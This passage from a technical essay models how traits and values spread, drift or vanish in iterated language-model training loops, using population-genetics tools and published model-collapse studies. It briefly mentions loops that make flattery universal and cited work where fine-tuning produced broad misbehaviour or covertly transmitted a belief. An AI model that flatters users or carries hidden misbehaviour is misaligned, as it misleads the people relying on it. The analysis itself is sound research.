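Suppose the judge picks the trait in 55 percent of mixed pairs, so that $s=0.1$, and the trait appears in 1 percent of anchor answers. Setting $p'=p$ gives the frequency at which the loop settles:

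| Anchor share, $m$ | Long-run frequency of the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% |

These calculations are also illustrative. The trait goes from common to rare as the anchor's share rises from 5 to 10 percent. While a trait is rare, its frequency is multiplied by about $(1-m)(1+s)$ each round, not counting new copies from the anchor data, where $m$ is the anchor's share and $s$ is the strength of selection. The trait spreads on its own only if $m$ is less than $s/(1+s)$, which is about 9 percent here. For a weak judge this threshold is close to $s$, so the anchor's share has to exceed roughly the strength of selection to stop the trait from spreading on its own.

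A variant that suits an island may not survive a constant inflow of others. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) sorts the possible outcomes by $m/s$, the ratio of the migration rate to the strength of selection. *The effect of linkage on establishment and survival of locally beneficial mutations* (2013) similarly uses a critical migration rate, below which a new variant can invade. In its weak-selection example, the variant has a 2 percent advantage and the critical rate is also about 2 percent.

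A trait can take many rounds to approach its long-run level, however. With a weak judge and a 2 percent anchor, a trait that starts at 1 percent reaches only 2.4 percent after ten rounds and takes more than 50 to pass 40 percent. In a short loop, a weak judge has little effect on a rare trait with or without an anchor. But a judge that always picks the trait would raise it from 1 percent to about 86 percent in ten rounds, even with a 10 percent anchor. Only an anchor share above one half would keep the trait from spreading under such a judge.

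Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When a judge chooses among $K$ candidates, selection can enlarge the difference between two versions of a loop by at most a factor of $K$. If the anchor's share is greater than $(K-1)/K$, which is one half for pairs and three quarters for groups of four, mixing shrinks the difference by more than selection can enlarge it. The loop then converges on a single end state, which depends on the anchor data, their share and the judge, but not on the starting model.

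The anchor also removes the extreme sensitivity to small changes in rewards that Zhao and colleagues found without one. With pairs of candidates and a 60 percent anchor, changing rewards by up to 0.1 shifts the share of any behaviour by at most 10 percentage points, however many rounds follow. Average reward can still improve on the starting model. The required anchor shares are high because they cover the worst case, and a weak judge needs a much smaller anchor. For a finite number of candidates, though, they did not establish whether the loop always converges below the threshold.

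The penalty in DPO for moving away from a reference model can also limit selection. If the original model remains the reference and the rewards stay fixed, every round has the same ideal result, which is each answer's original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward advantage of 0.2, a trait rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent and stays there. If the developer instead resets the reference to the latest model after each round, the trait reaches 36 percent in the second round and 80 percent in the third.

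### The guarantee for self-rewarding loops

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* contains what looks like a more ambitious guarantee, because it needs no anchor data or outside judge. In its main theorem, the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. Whether this is reassuring depends on what "poor" means. The paper measures it with the policy condition number:

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

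Here $y^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$, and the average is over prompts. If the model always gives its top answer a probability of one, $\kappa$ is 1. If that probability is always one half, $\kappa$ is 2, and if the model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand answers, $\kappa$ is 1,000. A poor start therefore means that the model gives its top answers low probability, regardless of its values.

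Because this loop rewards the answers that the model already finds likely, $\kappa$ approaches a stable level $U$:

$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U),\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

$T$ is the number of rounds, $n$ is the number of examples in each round, and $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, $q$ is about 1/11, ignoring constants, so any excess uncertainty disappears within a few rounds.

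The theorem assumes that the ideal result of each round lies within the class of models being trained, that $c$ stays above zero, and that the top answer always leads the runner-up by some minimum margin. The paper covers finite classes of models and a simple linear class, and leaves full transformers to future work.

The benefit of extra rounds is also limited, because they can at most halve the bound on the chance of ending with an unsure model, leaving logarithmic factors aside. The bound has two parts, a permanent one proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$ and one proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ that fades with more rounds. The definition of $c$ includes the first model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the fading part is never larger than the permanent one.

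More importantly, correcting a poor start in this sense is different from keeping good values. Take a model that favours candour in 60 percent of its answers and tact in 40 percent. Its $\kappa$ is 1.67. As candour takes over, $\kappa$ falls towards 1, which is success by the theorem's measure, but variation $H$ also falls from 0.48 towards zero. If the 60 percent had been flattery, the same process would have made flattery universal. According to the paper, the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem guarantees that the loop strengthens the model's existing preferences, which supports the view that the judge decides more than the view that loops stay near their start.

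### What an anchor preserves

An anchor holds a trait near its level in the anchor data, whether or not that level is good. If 30 percent of the anchor answers flatter the user, they will pull the loop towards 30 percent flattery, even if the starting model never flattered anyone. Anchor answers are easy to get from the original model, but they preserve that model's bad traits.

An anchor's protection of a trait depends on its share of the answers that bear on that trait. Bai and colleagues' human data did not cover the tone an assistant takes with hostile users, so $m$ would be zero for that trait and the anchor would not protect it. Anchor prompts therefore need to cover the situations where the developer wants behaviour to stay the same.

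A coarse measure can miss a loss even when coverage is good. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* includes an experiment on small pictures of clothing, with fresh real pictures in every round and random changes to some of the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Other items had moved into the category. Similarly, a grader could call the same share of answers candid while the plainest and most useful ones disappear.

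Finally, an anchor limits good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose 60 percent of the anchor answers admit uncertainty where they should, and the judge prefers such answers in 55 percent of mixed pairs. With no anchor, the judge's preference would eventually bring the share of such answers from the model close to 100 percent. A 20 percent anchor would hold that share at about 69 percent. Developers who want the judge to improve a trait therefore have to update the anchor data too, or keep that trait out of the data.

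## How large the population is in a round of training

Nearly every formula so far contains $N$, the number of independent answers in a round. But one could reasonably count several other things in a round instead, and the choice greatly changes the predictions.

The first stage of Constitutional AI used 182,831 prompts and four rewrites of each answer. This example assumes that each answer is 200 tokens long and that one prompt in a thousand bears on the value in question. The last column gives the average time pure drift would take to fix a trait that starts evenly split.

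| Unit | Number in the round | Average rounds to fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 146 million | about 200 million |
| Answer | 731,000 | about 1 million |
| Prompt | 183,000 | about 250,000 |
| Prompt that brings out the value | 183 | about 250 |
| Constitutional principle | 16 | about 22 |
| Model | 1 | 1 |

Riis measures the population in tokens. This is right for his simplest model, where the variants are words and each word is a separate draw. But a value belongs to a whole answer. Once an answer has opened by advising candour, most of the remaining tokens follow from that choice, so even a long answer is close to one copy of the trait. The four rewrites of an answer aren't independent, so the population size is somewhere between the number of prompts and the number of answers, counting only prompts that bear on the value and the answers to them.

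The number of principles hardly affects drift if the training program draws one at random for each comparison, as Bai and colleagues did, because the effects of the draws average out over thousands of comparisons. But suppose a developer drew a single principle for a whole round of 5,000 comparisons. If half the principles make the judge pick tact in 60 percent of mixed pairs and the other half in 40 percent, an evenly split trait moves about 5 percentage points up or down each round, as much random movement as only 100 independent answers would produce.

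If we count models, the population size is 1 and every trait becomes fixed after one round, which would be absurd. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, found an effective size of 1 when everyone learns from a single individual, but each of their individuals has only one variant, whereas a language model can answer candidly half the time and pass on that mixture.

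The best unit for counting the population is therefore an independent answer to a prompt that brings out the value. A developer can estimate the effective number of such answers from how much the trait varies between repeated runs, without having to identify each one.

### Estimating the number from repeated runs

The variance formula for drift, turned round, defines the variance effective size:

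$$N_e=\frac{p(1-p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta p)}$$

Here $p$ is the trait's frequency in the parent model and $\Delta p$ is the change over one round. Deffner and colleagues distinguish the variance effective size from the inbreeding effective size, which depends on how often two individuals copied the same parent. If two parents with different variants have thousands of offspring, many offspring share a parent but each variant's frequency stays near 50%, so the inbreeding size is small and the variance size is large. We use the variance size here because we want to know how far a frequency moves.

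To estimate it, start from one parent model and run the same round 20 times. In each run, redraw everything that the real pipeline draws afresh, including the prompts, the sampled answers, the principles and the order of training examples. Then measure the trait in all 20 resulting models. If the parent showed it in 30 percent of answers and the standard deviation between the new models is 5 percentage points,

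$$N_e=\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.05^2}=84$$

Whether the data set contains 500 answers or 500,000, the trait moves about as much as it would if 84 independent answers determined it.

If the 20 models average 36 percent instead of 30, something is pushing the trait in a consistent direction, probably the judge or the model's prior. Only the spread around 36 percent counts as drift.

Part of the spread also comes from the test. If the 5-point figure comes from 200 independent test answers per model, measurement error accounts for about 0.00105 of the 0.0025 variance. Subtracting it raises the estimate of $N_e$ from 84 to about 145. The choice of test questions matters as well. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used only 12 questions per trait in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, and they acknowledge that these don't capture all the ways a trait could appear.

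A few runs give only a rough estimate of the population size. If the estimate is 84, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 39 to 145 with 20 runs, 10 to 234 with five, and 2 to 310 with three. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds, notes that comparisons across repeated runs are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Published figures suggest that $N_e$ can be surprisingly small. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times on the same data with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. If that score behaves like a frequency, the range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points and an $N_e$ of roughly 120. Some of the spread may come from randomness in the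 test answers, but none comes from sampling of training answers, because all five runs used the same data.

This is training noise, not finite sampling, but it also has no expected direction and can build up over rounds in the same way, so the estimate should include it. It also limits the benefit of more data. If training noise alone corresponds to an $N_e$ of 120, even a million fresh answers per round can't raise the overall $N_e$ above 120.

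The effective population size, $N_e$, also depends on the trait. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, while the rate of a behaviour it calls fallback ranged from 3 to 41 percent. That range implies an $N_e$ of about 3 for fallback, but three runs are too few for a reliable estimate. The consistent use of Greek doesn't imply a large $N_e$, because a trait at 100 percent has no variation to lose and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

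*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that models trained with different seeds agree more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. An $N_e$ measured on a common trait could therefore be misleading for a rare one, so rare traits may need their own estimates.

### Why it is usually smaller than the data set

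Correlated answers are one cause. If answers come in groups of $k$, and $r$ is the correlation in the trait between answers in the same group, then

$$N_e=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For the 731,000 rewrites in groups of four, a correlation of 0.8 would give about 215,000.

Software can produce much stronger correlations. *Break Step* explains that when a whole batch shares one random seed, vLLM, a widely used text-generation program, uses the same random numbers at the same position in every answer. As a result, unrelated answers tend to contain the same words in the same places. In the paper's simplified model, the frequency of a rare word at a given position has about a thousand times the variance it would have with 2,100 independent texts, which implies an $N_e$ of about 2. The paper also examines data released from a published pipeline that sent 64 copies of a prompt at a time with one seed.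 In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times.

If all 20 repeat runs use the same sampling seed, every model trains on the same answers, and the estimate of $N_e$ comes out too high. Each answer should have its own seed, and all the seeds should change from run to run, unless the real pipeline shares seeds, in which case the test should share them in the same way.

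Similar answers are not necessarily correlated in this sense. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves and resemble one another even on open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that the original comparison used answers to unrelated prompts, and that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after allowing for that. Even the remaining similarity may not mean that the answers are correlated, because a model that favours tact 95 percent of the time will write many similar answers even if each is an independent draw. Such a model has little variation left to lose, but it does not necessarily lose that variation quickly.

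Differences between prompts can make $N_e$ larger than the data set. Suppose every round uses the same 1,000 prompts, and the model answers half of them candidly 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. Overall candour is 50 percent, but the share of candid answers varies much less from round to round than the share of heads in 1,000 coin flips would, and $N_e$ is about 2,800 if the model learns each kind of prompt separately. Deffner and colleagues find a similar effect in simulated societies where people learn only from close neighbours, which evens out how much influence each person has.

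Unequal influence lowers $N_e$. If each answer has a weight $w_i$ in training and the weights sum to 1, $N_e$ is $1/\sum w_i^2$. With 1,000 answers, ten of which carry half the total weight, $N_e$ is about 40. DPO has a similar effect, because the pairs that the model orders most wrongly influence the update most. Deffner and colleagues describe a limiting case in which only $R$ individuals serve as role models and $N_e$ equals $R$, however many people copy them. Likewise, 10,000 answers that imitate 40 sample answers may have an $N_e$ of only about 40 for any trait copied from the samples.

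In best-of-$k$ selection, the drift of a neutral trait, one that doesn't affect the judge's choice, depends on the number of answers kept, not the number generated. If the judge keeps one of every four answers, 20,000 candidates leave 5,000 for training, and the trait drifts as it would in a sample of 5,000. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, prove the equivalent result for search algorithms that sample candidates from a probability model, keep the best and update the model from them.

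The effective number can be lower still if selection repeatedly favours the same few lineages. In *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) simulate organisms that inherit a quality but reproduce according to a noisy measure of it. They measure effective size by how many generations separate two individuals from their common ancestor, and find it is far smaller than the actual population. Keeping fewer individuals speeds up improvement only to a point, beyond which the survivors are mostly lucky. By analogy, moving from best-of-4 to best-of-64 with a noisy judge could remove a lot of variation for little improvement. The loss is probably smaller in a language model, because it learns from all the kept answers together, whereas each simulated organism has a single parent.

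### Sampling settings that remove rare answers

Developers often generate text with settings that favour likely words. This reduces variation, but it isn't drift, because it pushes in the same direction every time.

A temperature $T$ below 1 raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. Suppose one word decides whether an answer is candid, and the candid word has a 10 percent chance. At a temperature of 0.8, its share falls to 6 percent after one round and about 0.1 percent after five, even with unlimited data. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their total probability reaches a threshold such as 95 percent, so if the split is 96 to 4, the rarer word never appears.

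Repeated runs would show this clearly if the developer looked at the average. All 20 models would lose the 4 percent option, so the spread between them would be zero and the formula would give an infinite $N_e$ even though the option had disappeared. A larger sample reduces drift but does not counter the effect of these settings.

### Two ways to replace part of the data

Riis models partial replacement in two ways, which give quite different effective sizes. In the main text, the program generates a full batch of $M$ words, and the new frequency is a weighted average of the batch frequency, with weight $\alpha$, and the old frequency, with weight $1-\alpha$. Only the batch has sampling error, so the variance of the new frequency is $\alpha^2p(1-p)/M$ and $N_e=M/\alpha^2$.

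In the appendix, the text has a fixed length of $M$ words. The program keeps $(1-\alpha)M$ old words at random and draws $\alpha M$ new ones. The new words add a variance of $\alpha p(1-p)/M$, and the random choice of which old words to keep adds another $\alpha(1-\alpha)p(1-p)/M$. Together they give the formula quoted earlier, $N_e=M/[\alpha(2-\alpha)]$.

When the program replaces a quarter of the text, the main text's method gives an $N_e$ of $16M$ and the appendix's method gives about $2.3M$. With full replacement, both methods give $M$.

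The appendix gives $N_e$ as $M/[2\alpha(2-\alpha)]$ because it uses the two-copy convention, in which the variance is $p(1-p)/(2N_e)$. Using this value in the one-copy formulas overestimates the speed of drift by a factor of two.

The appendix's method describes a developer who keeps a data set of fixed size and discards old examples at random. The main text's formula has the same form as one in Doerr and Zheng's analysis, where the model moves only a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards each new sample. That is closer to light continued training, in which the weights keep much of the old behaviour. With 500 answers and $\rho=0.1$, $N_e$ is 50,000.

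Smaller updates also weaken the judge's influence, but only in proportion to $\rho$, while the variance from drift falls in proportion to $\rho^2$. The judge's preferences therefore matter more relative to chance, even though each round changes the model less.

### Where the genetic analogy is weakest

A behaviour missing from one batch of answers may still be present in the model, whereas a gene variant that has disappeared from a closed population can return only by mutation. *Break Step* tests this directly. After three rounds with one reused seed, only 15 percent of the four-word sequences in a model's output were distinct. When the researchers gave each answer its own seed, essentially the same weights produced 82 percent, compared with over 99 percent for a model trained with independent seeds throughout. Most of the missing diversity had remained in the weights, although one phrase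 still opened 46 percent of the texts.

Even the word-count models that Riis studies can recover some of what they lose. If a three-word pattern disappears, the model falls back on shorter contexts and may produce the pattern again, though the text becomes more generic. But in the chains that Crutchfield and Whalen studied, a learner that had lost its memory of earlier symbols was very unlikely to regain it.

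When variants can return, a balance between loss and renewal replaces permanent fixation. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the standard measure of long-run diversity, due to the geneticists Motoo Kimura and James Crow:

$$\theta=2N_e u$$

If each copy has a chance $u$ of introducing a new variant, the long-run chance that two random copies differ is $\theta/(1+\theta)$, where $\theta = 2N_e u$. With an effective population size $N_e$ of 84, this chance is 63 percent if 1 percent of answers introduce a new variant, and 14 percent if only 0.1 percent do.

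The predictions about single rounds hold despite this objection. $N_e$ still measures how far a trait moves by chance, and rare variants are still the most likely to be missing from a sample. But the prediction that one variant must eventually replace the others permanently no longer holds. A developer should therefore test whether the model can still express a value before declaring it lost, rather than rely on its absence from the latest training data.

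Drift requires only a finite sample and a model updated from it. This weakens a second objection, that a model is one set of weights defining a distribution over answers rather than a population of organisms. Doerr and Zheng's algorithms also use a probability model in place of a population, and they still drift. For a neutral trait starting at an even split, Doerr and Zheng prove that the time to fixation grows in proportion to the number of samples kept, divided by $\rho^2$.

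Predictions about competition between whole models need further assumptions. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies evolutionary dynamics to lineages of models only under explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection. A developer may meet these assumptions by training five successors and releasing the best, but not by training only one. Training several successors can also reduce drift. If the next round takes equal numbers of answers from five independently trained models, their random errors partly cancel, and $N_e$ for that step rises from 84 to about 420.

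The most serious objection is that traits share parameters. In genetics, genes close together on a chromosome are linked, so a neutral variant can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Two traits of a language model are similarly linked if training that changes one also changes the other. Sometimes the link is visible in the answers, as when Soubki and colleagues' model learned to follow hints because following them often led to correct answers. Roe and colleagues cite work on links that aren't visible. In one case, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produced broad misbehaviour, and in another, a model passed on a belief through data that never mentioned it.

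The hidden kind is closer to pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. Because a value can change in a round that contains no examples of it, any estimate of $N_e$ based on counting relevant prompts is unreliable. An estimate from repeated runs still works, because it includes random changes in the trait from any source.

Linkage between traits also changes how drift would affect a model's values as a whole. In the earlier example of fifty unrelated traits with 90 percent majorities, the minority variant eventually replaced the majority one in about five. If the same fifty traits come in five tightly linked blocks of ten, and the minority variants in each block are inherited together, the average is still five, but there is a 59 percent chance that no trait switches to its minority variant and a 41 percent chance that at least ten do.

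## What model-collapse experiments show about lost variation

When models train on earlier models' output, rare content can disappear and quality can then fall. Researchers call this model collapse. If finite sampling is the main cause, rare content should disappear first, it should disappear more slowly with larger samples, and separate runs of the same loop should reach different outcomes. The first prediction is easy to confirm but is a weak test of drift, because a judge, a low sampling temperature or a model's own bias can also remove rare content first.

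### The first well-known experiment

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on articles held back from training from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

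The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained a successor on the output. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times with different random seeds. With only synthetic data, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

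Later generations wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, which fits the prediction about rare content. But they also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. For example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Drift can't add content, so something else must have produced this text.

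Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error that could be responsible:

- Statistical approximation error comes from the finite number of samples, and disappears as that number grows to infinity.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. If this were the only error, it would occur once, in the first generation.
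- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for example from a tendency of the training algorithm to prefer certain solutions. It remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Only the first is drift in the population-genetics sense, because it has no expected direction and its size depends on the number of samples. The other two usually push in the same direction each time, much like the prior bias in iterated learning.

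The researchers call sampling error the primary type of error and prove that it is enough to cause collapse eventually. Their language-model experiment is poor evidence for that, however, because they generated the text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. Standard beam search involves no random draws. It would remove unlikely wording in every round even from an infinitely large data set, so the experiment can't separate drift from a consistent preference for probable text.

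### How quickly sampling alone removes content

Theorists have since worked out how fast collapse would be if sampling were the only cause. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, follow a single word through a loop with replacement. Each copy of a rare word leaves one copy in the next data set on average, but it often leaves none, and then its line ends, as a surname dies out in a family without heirs. If the original data contain $\lambda$ copies of the word, the chance that it has vanished by round $k$ is about

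$$e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}$$

The number $g_k$ always lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$, so the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred at the start. The formula gives these chances of loss:

| Copies in the original data | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds | Lost after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
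| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 20 | effectively zero | 3% | 68% |
| 100 | effectively zero | effectively zero | 14% |

The first two predictions are visible in the table. Rare words disappear first, and a data set ten times as large has ten times as many copies of each word, so every word moves down the table. Suresh and colleagues tested the formula on WikiText-2, using models that count words and short word sequences to generate a million tokens per round. The share of the vocabulary that survived closely matched the theory, even for models that use several words of context, which the proof does not cover. They conclude that forgetting would be slow if language models copied their training data this faithfully.

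Seddik and colleagues ran ten-sample simulations that started from a distribution over 52 tokens. Their bounds put the average time to total collapse, when only one token remains, between about 9 and 82 rounds. They also trained small character-level transformers on Shakespeare. To limit errors from model design, they treated the first trained model as the ground truth and gave every successor the same architecture. Models trained only on synthetic data kept moving away from the first generation, but mixing in original data stabilised them.

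How much would samples have to grow to prevent collapse altogether? Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat the loop as a random walk in which each round's estimate takes a step away from the last. With $n_t$ samples in round $t$, a typical step has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n_t}$. If the steps have no preferred direction, they partly cancel, and it is their squares that add up:

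$$\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\frac{1}{n_3}+\cdots$$

This sum stays finite if the sample grows faster than linearly, as Ferretti and Ribeca also require. Growth as $t^{1.1}$ is enough. If every estimate instead errs in the same direction by about $1/\sqrt{n_t}$, the sizes of the errors add up directly, and the sample has to grow faster than $t^2$ to keep the total finite. By the hundredth round, it would have to be over 10,000 times its original size rather than a little over 100 times.

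Even that result assumes a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The effects of a biased judge or a low temperature don't shrink, so more data can't prevent the losses they cause.

Xu, He and Cheng also point out that averages over many loops can mislead a developer who will run only one. They simulated 10,000 loops that repeatedly estimated the spread of a bell curve from 100 samples. After 100 rounds, about 10 percent of the loops had lost at least 95 percent of the original variance, and after 500 rounds more than 70 percent had. In theory the average variance doesn't change, because a few loops gain enough variance to offset the losses in the others.

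### Variation lost in generated text

In theory, large samples should lose very little variation in a few rounds. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured the loss in real models in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories. Each model then generated a complete replacement data set, which they used to train a fresh copy of OPT-350M, until they had six models in a row.

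They measured three kinds of diversity. For wording, they counted the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. For sentence structure, they compared diagrams of the grammatical links between words, and for meaning they compared numerical representations of sentences. The last two scores are average distances between pairs. All are percentages, and higher means more varied:

| Task | Kind of diversity | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
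|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The first model in each chain learned only from human text, yet its stories already showed more than four fifths of the total loss of variety in wording. Repeated training on model output therefore didn't cause most of that loss.

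The later losses are too fast for drift. Under pure resampling, the average distance between pairs of stories should shrink just as $H$ does. Structural diversity, one such average, fell by 54 percent over the five rounds between the first and sixth story models. Drift would cause a loss that large only if each round had about 7 independent stories, but the data set had 272,600. Drift should also shrink all such averages by the same proportion, but diversity of meaning rose slightly over the same rounds.

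In one version of the story experiment, human stories that no earlier model had seen made up a fifth of each round's training data. They barely slowed the decline in structural diversity, although under the migration formula this much human data should have held the loss to about a third, even if $N_e$ really were 7. In another version, a filter discarded the fifth of the synthetic stories that it rated least acceptable as English, and diversity fell faster. Guo, Shang and colleagues suggest that such filters favour common, less inventive text, which would make them a form of selection.

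The sampling settings probably matter a great deal too. For stories, the temperature was 0.7 and the nucleus-sampling threshold was 90 percent. For news summaries, they were 0.3 and 10 percent, which leaves the model almost no choice of words.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested whether the kind of human text makes a difference. In each of 20 generations, they trained a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 texts from a pool that grew as they added synthetic and new human texts every generation. For tweets, almost nothing changed when a sixteenth of the added texts were synthetic. The losses grew as the synthetic share rose to an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off at about a half. At that share, 2,000 new human tweets still entered the pool each generation, which should have been plenty to prevent drift.

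They then ran the loop on 800 clusters of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, using two proportions of synthetic data for each, and looked for properties of the human text that predicted the damage. Varied wording was associated with larger losses of quality and of diversity in meaning. High-quality text was associated with smaller losses of both, and text with varied meaning tended to keep its quality better. Drift does not explain this well, because the formula predicts the same proportional loss of variation for any text at a given sample size. These are correlations, though, and the clusters may differ in unmeasured ways.

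### Variation lost in one round of preference training

None of those loops included preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured its effect in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a snapshot after each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. These are the remaining percentages of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the tasks, for two versions with 7 billion parameters:

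| After this stage | Instruct version | Think version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 38% |
| DPO | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34% | 38% |

(The Think version reasons at length before it answers, but the comparison uses only its final answers.)

In the Instruct version, one round of DPO on about 260,000 pairs reduced diversity from 62 to 39 percent of the original level. Setting $1-1/N$ equal to 39/62 gives an $N$ of about 2.7. Sampling could therefore explain the loss only if the 260,000 pairs carried no more independent information than three answers.

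The narrowing extends to prompts the model never trained on. Nine of the 15 tasks shared almost no text with the training data, and their results were consistent with the others. Drift could depend on the number of pairs per prompt, which may be only one or two. If the model learned each prompt separately, a sample that small would remove nearly all the variation in its answers to that prompt, but it can't explain the narrowing on prompts outside the training data.

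Fine-tuning also restored some diversity. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version, at 38 percent, and rose to 62 percent after training on about 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources. Drift alone reduces variation on average, so an increase this large suggests that the content of the data was responsible. The Think version had learned from the output of only two models, which Karouzos and colleagues consider a likely reason for its early loss of diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's answers, and can raise or lower their diversity towards that of the target data.

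*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree, both DPO and the older method of reinforcement learning with a preference model greatly over-represent the majority view. Suppose 60 percent of judgments favour candour over tact, and the model starts out evenly split. The implied reward difference is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Training, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the odds of candour by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $\beta=0.1$. The model then recommends candour in 98 percent of its answers, and $H$ falls from 0.5 to 0.03 in one round.

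Training often stops before it reaches this ideal result, so real losses can be smaller. But the calculation assumes unlimited data, and a larger sample would only make the outcome more certain. People also tend to prefer answers that were already likely under the pretrained model, even among equally correct ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that such effects persist as preference data grow.

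In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tracked diversity over six rounds of self-training. They had Mistral-7B write either 10 or 50 solutions to each maths problem, compared the final answers with an answer key, and trained it on up to five pairs of correct and incorrect solutions per problem. Diversity fell from round to round, and it fell further with 50 solutions than with 10. In the best-performing round of each setup, the score for varied wording among correct solutions to grade-school problems was 0.309 with 50 solutions and 0.345 with 10.

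Both versions kept at most five pairs per problem for training, so this isn't quite a test of sample size. A larger pool should still have supplied more of those pairs, so drift would predict equal or smaller losses. The variation also seems to have remained partly recoverable. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts was right stayed about the same throughout, which suggests training mostly made correct solutions more frequent. When Qin and colleagues deliberately chose varied solutions from the larger pool, the score rose to 0.440 with almost no change in accuracy.

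### Where separate runs end

The third prediction is the best test of drift, because judges and biases usually push every run the same way. Simple simulations confirm the prediction. Suresh and colleagues ran 25 loops with 100 samples per round, each starting with a variant at 20 percent. The variant disappeared in some loops and reached 100 percent in others. In Seddik and colleagues' simulations, different runs ended on different tokens.

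Drift would make separate runs diverge, but language models have so far tended to converge. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's ten-round experiment, runs with different seeds became more alike. Kovač and colleagues found a similar pattern in political opinions. They trained models on five mixtures of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had a larger model rate the political lean of each loop's output. Output from the strongly partisan mixtures moved towards the centre, while output from the moderately left-wing mixture moved further left and output from the moderately right-wing one crossed over to the left. These results would fit if every loop were moving towards one point slightly left of centre. Under drift, the average lean over many runs would stay where it started.

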